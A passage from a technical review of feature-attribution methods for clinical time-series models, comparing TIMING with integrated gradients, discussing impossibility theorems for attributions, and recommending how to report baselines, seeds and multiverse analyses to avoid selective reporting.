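where $F_c$ is the probability of the predicted class and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. TIMING averages this over random choices of $M$ in which the entry itself shrinks. To save time, it draws a new $M$ at each integration step instead of repeating the whole integral. By default, it keeps 50 segments at each step, each 10 to 48 time steps long and from a single feature. By a rough calculation, more than half of a 48-hour record with 32 features then stays at its actual values.

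This method gives up completeness, so the completeness gap can no longer reveal numerical errors.

The main experiments used a GRU, a type of recurrent network, on six real datasets. MIMIC-III contains 22,988 intensive-care admissions. The others contain recordings of physical activity (PAM), simulated boiler faults, brain activity (Epilepsy), semiconductor production (Wafer) and the power use of two freezers. These are the cumulative prediction differences after removing 10% of the entries, averaged over five repetitions:

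| Dataset | Integrated gradients, average replacement | TIMING, average replacement | Integrated gradients, zero replacement | TIMING, zero replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.243 | 0.250 | 0.549 | 0.597 |
| PAM | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Boiler | 0.759 | 1.259 | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Epilepsy | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Wafer | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

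TIMING clearly beat integrated gradients on Boiler and Wafer. Its lead was about half to twice the standard errors on MIMIC-III, PAM and Epilepsy, and far smaller than the standard error on Freezer. Both TIMING and integrated gradients usually did much better than methods designed for time series. On MIMIC-III, with 50 removals and zeros as replacement values, TIMING scored 0.366 and integrated gradients 0.342, while Extrmask, the best of the time series methods, scored 0.204. TIMING also beat integrated gradients with a transformer (0.109 against 0.103) and a convolutional network (1.173 against 0.925).

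The replacement value affects these comparisons. On MIMIC-III, TIMING's lead over integrated gradients is 9% with zeros but 3% with averages. GradSHAP, a related gradient method, scored below integrated gradients with zeros (0.522) but slightly above it with averages (0.250). Both GradSHAP differences are within the standard errors, but they are in the direction a shared zero would produce. TIMING has another built-in advantage because the removal test creates the same kind of input as its path, with some entries at or close to zero and others at their actual values.

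On Switch-Feature, TIMING had a higher cumulative score than ContraLSP, another mask-learning method (0.208 against 0.158), but lower recall of the points marked as important (0.434 against 0.851). Because those markings are doubtful, these results don't settle which method describes the network better.

### Later evidence on TIMING

Kim and colleagues also found that integrated gradients typically beats recent methods, in their case at explaining *changes* in a prediction between two times. This is not independent support, because the three people who wrote TIMING also worked on this later paper. Kim and colleagues also point out that the cumulative score ignores the order of the entries within the top $K$ and the sizes of their attributions, so they add one score that averages over all values of $K$ and another that correlates attributions with the changes in output.

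Kim and colleagues' new method, SWING, uses the previous window of real data as the baseline and moves through the windows in between. They report that it outperforms the existing methods, so the case for segment masking specifically is no stronger.

The planted-signal results above don't depend on the cumulative score, and they support the broader claim that integrated gradients can compete with methods built for time series. No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison between TIMING and integrated gradients with several replacement values.

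### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study what a user can infer from an attribution about the model's behaviour near the actual input. For example, the user might want to know whether a small increase in lactate would raise or lower the score. Their main theorem has four premises:

1. The feature can vary over a range wider than the small changes of interest, and the baseline has some chance of falling in that range but outside the small changes. A baseline of 0 satisfies this if the patient's value is 2 and the question concerns values from 1.5 to 2.5.

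2. The model class is rich enough to contain functions with either behaviour near the input and a piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Networks with ReLU units can represent such functions if they are large enough.

3. The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify.

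4. The user decides from the attributions alone, without querying the model.

Under these premises, the user can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. Let specificity be the probability of correctly recognising one behaviour, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the other, each for the hardest model with that behaviour. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity} ,$$

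and a coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both.

The proof builds two models with opposite behaviour and the same attribution. In this constructed example with one feature, straight lines connect the points:

| Model | Output at 0 (baseline) | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 (input) | Output at 2.5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises near the input | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Falls near the input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

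By completeness, the attribution depends only on the model's outputs at 0 and 2, so we can't infer the slope at 2 from it. Changing the model's shape between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input can produce any attribution.

Grouping features doesn't avoid the problem, because Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same result for any set of features. TIMING doesn't avoid it either, even though it doesn't satisfy completeness. The models in the proof are sums of separate functions of each feature. In such models, keeping other entries at their actual values makes no difference, so TIMING gives the same attributions as integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

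The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for a particular trained network. It also doesn't contradict their meaning as shares of the difference from the baseline. For the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that the signs of the attribution and the slope at $x = 1$ disagree between a quarter and a half of the time. But their proof leaves out the baseline's average value, so it holds only if that average is zero. For $n = 2$ and a single baseline at 0.8, which meets their stated conditions, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time, so a baseline near the input can make the attribution much more informative about the local slope.

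They also tested real networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten seeds for each. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

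Part of the failure at predicting direction comes from taking a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model where more lactate means more risk, a patient with below-average lactate gets a negative attribution for lactate if the baseline is the mean. Dividing that attribution by the lactate value minus the baseline would recover the correct direction. This problem probably helps explain why a baseline of minimum values generally did better, since no value is below the minimum.

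### Questions that direct tests can answer

Some narrower questions need no attribution method. To find out whether the risk score would have been lower if lactate had not changed since yesterday, the analyst sets lactate to yesterday's value of 3.5 and runs the model once. The score falls from 4.2 to 3.95. For a small enough change in one feature, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to it.

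To test sensitivity over a wider range, Bilodeau and colleagues sample $n$ random values of a feature within a distance $\delta$ and check whether the output changes. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range. The test never reports a change for a model whose output is constant there, and it detects a real one with probability

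$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations give a probability of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features: ten features under the same conditions need an estimated 20,000 evaluations to reach 90%. For a large group of laboratory tests over many hours, it is more practical to try a few realistic changes, such as restoring all of yesterday's results together.

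## Reporting attribution results

A statement such as "laboratory tests accounted for 58% of the attribution" depends on the baseline, the scaling, the placeholder and the random seed, so readers need to know all four to judge it. Published studies often give little more than a ranking. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found explanations in 64 studies, usually as one ranking of features for the whole model. Most studies in the review shared no code, calculator or usable model, so readers often can't work out the missing details themselves.

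### What to report

With these ten items, another analyst could repeat the calculation and judge how much the result depends on the settings:

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Target output | A logit and a probability can rank the same features differently. |
| Baseline in original units, including what is observed or missing | "All zeros" describes a different patient under each scaling. |
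| Scaling, and whether it happens before or inside the model | Logarithms and normalisation by window can change the path. |
| Missing-value encoding, and the missing rate for each group | A placeholder can create or hide attribution, especially in rarely measured groups. |
| Training tasks and loss weights | An extra task can change which inputs the model uses for the first one. |
| Number of steps, and the completeness gap beside the output difference | A gap of 0.01 is small if the difference is 2 and large if it is 0.02. |
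| Aggregation rule, the groups and the records explained | Dropping the signs earlier or later can reverse the order of two groups. |
| Number of seeds for each setting | One network can't show how much retraining changes the result. |
| Alternatives tried, including discarded ones | Otherwise readers can't tell whether the analyst picked a convenient result. |
| Range of each group share | A difference between groups may disappear under another reasonable setting. |

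*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of detecting depression from brain recordings, covers several of these items in a few sentences. It used 100 steps and two baselines: zeros, and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. It averaged absolute attributions over time, combined them by person, and then averaged over the cross-validation folds. It also states that all 4,000 explained samples were true positives, so readers know that the results describe only correctly detected cases of depression.

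Reporting a second baseline doesn't undermine the first. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one.

The range of a group share grows with the number of models. If the share varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, ten models typically span about 6 points and a hundred span about 10. It is therefore better to average over the seeds in each setting, report the range of those averages, and give the standard deviation between seeds separately.

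Resampling patients can't replace retraining as a test of whether attributions are stable. *Screening Signals of Reference-Defined Metabolic Syndrome Using HbA1c and LDL Cholesterol* resampled patients to test its SHAP ranking, but explained the same model throughout. *HepDecide*, a prototype for supporting decisions about liver disease, comes closer to what readers need. It reports that the top five features accounted for 58% to 73% of the total absolute attribution in three models, and gives the full results for each. Part of that range may come from the explainer, because *HepDecide* used different versions of SHAP for different types of model.

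### The same result written twice

This constructed paragraph reports a single model:

> Integrated gradients showed that laboratory tests were the most important predictors of death (58%), followed by vital signs (28%) and background information (14%).

A fuller version reports the crossed experiment with 180 models:

> We explained the logit of death in hospital for 1,000 randomly chosen test patients. The baseline was a healthy patient with every value observed (heart rate 70, lactate 1; the supplement lists the rest). Before training, we chose 18 settings by combining three scalings applied before the network, three encodings of missing values, and two training targets (death alone, or death and standardised length of stay with equal loss weights). We trained ten networks per setting, and 174 of the 180 met our accuracy rule. For each patient, we added up the signed attributions for laboratory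 tests, vital signs and background information, including those of missingness indicators. We averaged each group's absolute totals over patients, then divided by the sum of the three averages to get its share. With 200 steps, the completeness gap was below 0.02 for 99% of patients, against a median output difference of 2.1. Average shares ranged across settings from 40% to 60% for laboratory tests, 26% to 46% for vital signs and 12% to 16% for background information, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 2 points. Laboratory tests had the largest share in 16 settings, and vital signs in the two that combined min-max scaling with carried-forward values, so we do not rank these two groups. Background information had the smallest share in every setting. The missing rates were 88% for laboratory tests, 6% for vital signs and 0% for background information.

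Writing "the logit of death" instead of "predictors of death" keeps readers from taking the attribution shares as a finding about why patients die. Describing the baseline prevents them from assuming it is the average patient, which could give different shares.

The ranges show that the 58% depends on the settings as well as the data. Readers can use the standard deviation between seeds to check that the settings matter. With ten seeds each, chance alone would spread the 18 averages over only about 2 points, but the laboratory share varies by 20 points.

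If a report names the two settings that reverse the order, a hospital that uses min-max scaling and carried-forward values will know not to expect laboratory tests to come first. The missing rates show that most laboratory entries are placeholders, so the laboratory tests' share of the attribution partly reflects how the team encoded missing values. Reporting the count of 174 out of 180 keeps an analyst from quietly dropping models with unwelcome results.

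Most of the first paragraph of the longer version can go in the methods section. A short abstract could say, "Background information contributed least in all 18 settings, but the ranking of laboratory tests and vital signs depended on preprocessing."

### Claims about a model, a training procedure and the world

To support a claim about one trained model, researchers need only that model, the baseline and the target output. An example is "In the network now running on the ward, laboratory tests have a 58% share of the attribution relative to a healthy patient." This claim applies only until the hospital updates the network.

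A claim about models trained a particular way, such as "Networks trained with z-scoring and mean filling give laboratory tests an average share of 58%", needs results from several seeds. Even then, it applies only to similar data. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of work on colorectal cancer, warns that explanations may be unstable across preprocessing procedures, institutions and model updates.

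Even stable attributions don't provide the causal evidence needed for a claim about the world, such as "high lactate increases the risk of death". *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models for a severe gallbladder disease, discusses a study in which low potassium or sodium was an important feature, present in 87.7% of patients with the disease and 48.1% of those without. The review recommends calling it a "model-associated predictor" instead of a newly discovered risk factor, because the association may come from disease severity, treatment, or when and how a hospital takes measurements.

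Agreement with medical knowledge supports the claim that an attribution is plausible, but not that it is causal. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* examines models that predict blood sugar in diabetes. Clinicians and a literature review found that the model's patterns matched established evidence, and the paper concludes that the patterns reflect mechanisms rather than coincidental correlations. But a model can also learn a medically plausible pattern from a confounded association, so the match doesn't establish a mechanism.

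These replacements follow from the same distinctions:

| Avoid | Write instead |
|---|---|
| "Lactate caused the high score." | "Lactate accounted for 1.25 of the 1.85 difference from the average patient's score." |
| "Each extra unit of lactate adds 1.25." | "Raising lactate by one unit and rerunning the model added 0.5." |
| "The model ignores temperature." | "Temperature had an attribution near zero relative to this baseline." |
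| "Not measuring lactate lowers the risk." | "The model gives lower scores to patients without a lactate measurement." |
| "The explanation is robust." | "The same three features ranked highest in 9 of 10 networks." |

The first two mistakes are common, and Sarpong and Commey list versions of them among statements from published papers. The second is wrong even for the linear risk score, because 1.25 is the effect of a lactate level 2.5 units above the mean.

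### When to report a ranking

A ranking is reasonable when neighbouring items keep their order in nearly all the trained models in every defensible setting. There is no established cut-off, so the analyst should choose one, such as 90% of the models in each setting, before seeing the results.

If the same features always lead but change places, the report should list them as a set without an order. In a constructed example, these are the percentages of models in which each feature reaches the top three:

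| Feature | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 97% | 97% |
| Creatinine | 94% | 94% |
| Heart rate | 91% | 55% |
| Blood pressure | 12% | 48% |
| Age | 6% | 6% |

In case 1, the report can list lactate, creatinine and heart rate as the top three, provided the percentages also hold within each setting. In case 2, it should list only lactate and creatinine, because heart rate and blood pressure are almost equally likely to rank third.

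The analyst should not claim that one group matters more than another if the order reverses under a reasonable scaling, encoding or task set-up. This applies to the laboratory tests and vital signs above, even though laboratory tests led in 16 of 18 settings. That count depends on which options the analyst included, so it does not mean there is an 89% probability that laboratory tests matter more. Without min-max scaling, laboratory tests would have led in all 12 settings. The report should still include each group's share of the attribution.

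If the attribution ranking reverses when the baseline changes, for example from the average patient to yesterday's values, the report can still make a claim by giving both rankings and the question each one answers. An auditor can also report a deployed network's ranking even if it would change after retraining with another encoding, as long as nobody extends that ranking to other networks.

### What current guidelines cover

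*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, a 27-item checklist that replaced a 2015 version. The checklist is based on surveys and a consensus meeting with researchers, clinicians, patients and others. None of its items concerns explanations.

Item 12e of TRIPOD+AI is about measures of model performance, such as discrimination and calibration, although *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* says that items 12e and 14 require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation. Item 14 does concern fairness. Readers therefore learn little about how a study calculated its attributions from a statement that it followed TRIPOD+AI. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents an updated tool for scoring how completely papers follow the checklist, and a paper could presumably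 score full marks without naming a baseline.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, fill part of this gap with 14 items specifically about explanations in clinical decision support. Several concern whether clinicians find an explanation relevant, coherent and useful for action. Others cover confidence, consistency, causal validity and limitations. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items for attribution studies in any field. This is how the three compare with the ten items listed earlier:

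| Item | Collins and colleagues | Brankovic and colleagues | Sarpong and Commey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target output | The model's output, not the number explained | No | Yes |
| Baseline in original units | No | No | Baseline, not its units |
| Scaling and where it happens | Scaling, not where | No | No |
| Missing-value encoding and rate per group | Handling and amount, not by group | No | No |
| Tasks and loss weights | Only within "all model building steps" | No | No |
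| Steps and completeness gap | No | No | Steps and approximation error |
| Aggregation rule | No | No | Yes |
| Number of training seeds | No | Retraining with several seeds, as one option | No |
| Alternatives tried | Tuning, and a protocol if there is one | Sensitivity to design variations | No |
| Range of each group share | No | Confidence intervals for feature importance | No |

A study could satisfy all three checklists without reporting the baseline in clinical units, the missing rate for each group or the range of group shares across preprocessing settings. Sarpong and Commey require random seeds only for methods that sample, so a study of integrated gradients could comply using only one trained network.

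Their checklist also covers points outside the ten items. Researchers should state which axioms (such as completeness) the method satisfies and how it represents an absent feature. They should check whether attributions change after randomising the model's weights or the training labels, report at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and list the known failure modes that apply. The stability measures that Sarpong and Commey name mostly concern small changes to the input. In the jet-engine study described earlier, rankings hardly changed under slight noise but differed substantially between seeds, so passing such a test is little evidence that rankings will stay the same after retraining.

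Neither of the two newer checklists is an established standard. Sarpong and Commey call theirs a proposal. Brankovic and colleagues call theirs provisional and plan a wider consensus process. It is already listed by the EQUATOR Network, though, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research. According to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, no validated instrument yet measures both the technical fidelity of an explanation and its clinical relevance. A more recent 44-item consensus checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research* (2026), is for a different class of models.

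For now, a clinical team can use TRIPOD+AI for the prediction model, CLIX-M for clinical usefulness, and the ten items above for the attributions.

### Selective reporting

Trying many settings gives an analyst more results to choose from. Suppose laboratory tests and vital signs have equal shares on average, and which comes first depends only on the random seed. An analyst who trains five models and reports only one has a 97% chance of finding at least one with the order they prefer.

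In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) show that software can automate this kind of search. They used tools that try many combinations of preprocessing, model type and settings, and looked for models at least as accurate as a standard one but with a different SHAP explanation. In some datasets, no better model pushed the original top feature out of the top three, while in others nearly all did. Datasets were more vulnerable when their features carried overlapping information, which is a concern for hospital sequences. Because the search also changed the type of model, it probably found larger differences than scaling or encoding alone would produce.

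When a report gives results for only one setting, readers can't tell whether the analyst tried others first. Fixing the setting in advance prevents the analyst from choosing by result, but readers still see results for only one arbitrary choice. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) makes this point about preregistration and recommends a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) applies this approach to claims about how to train networks.

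*One Model Many Scores* (2023) uses a multiverse analysis to prevent selective reporting of fairness scores. A few decisions accounted for most of the variation. Repeating the whole analysis with five seeds gave very similar results, both for overall variation and for which decisions mattered most. This is encouraging for attribution studies, though fairness scores may be less sensitive to the seed than attributions are.

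Fixing the settings in advance and publishing all of them is therefore the better remedy, but analysts can still influence the result by choosing which settings to list. Including several near-copies of a favourable setting would exaggerate the support for its result. Including absurd settings would make every ranking look unstable, which could help a company avoid admitting that its model relies heavily on a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. So each setting needs a short justification and must meet an accuracy requirement.

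Analysts may also have good reasons to change the list after seeing results, for example if an encoding has a bug. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) notes that analysts might revise the list according to what seems reasonable afterwards and rerun everything. The report should give the results for the original list, with later additions dated and labelled. Registering the plan publicly makes it easier to verify which items were added later. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* finalised its analysis plan before fitting any models. With existing hospital data, however, analysts may already know some of the results when they write the plan.

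A paper can report every result and still be readable. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) finds no consensus on how to summarise a multiverse, but most studies use histograms or specification curves. A specification curve shows the results in order of size, with the choices behind each one. For the crossed experiment, the main text could show one specification curve for each group share. A supplementary file could have one row per trained model, giving its setting, seed, accuracy, completeness gap and group shares. This would take only 180 rows, including the six models that failed the accuracy rule.
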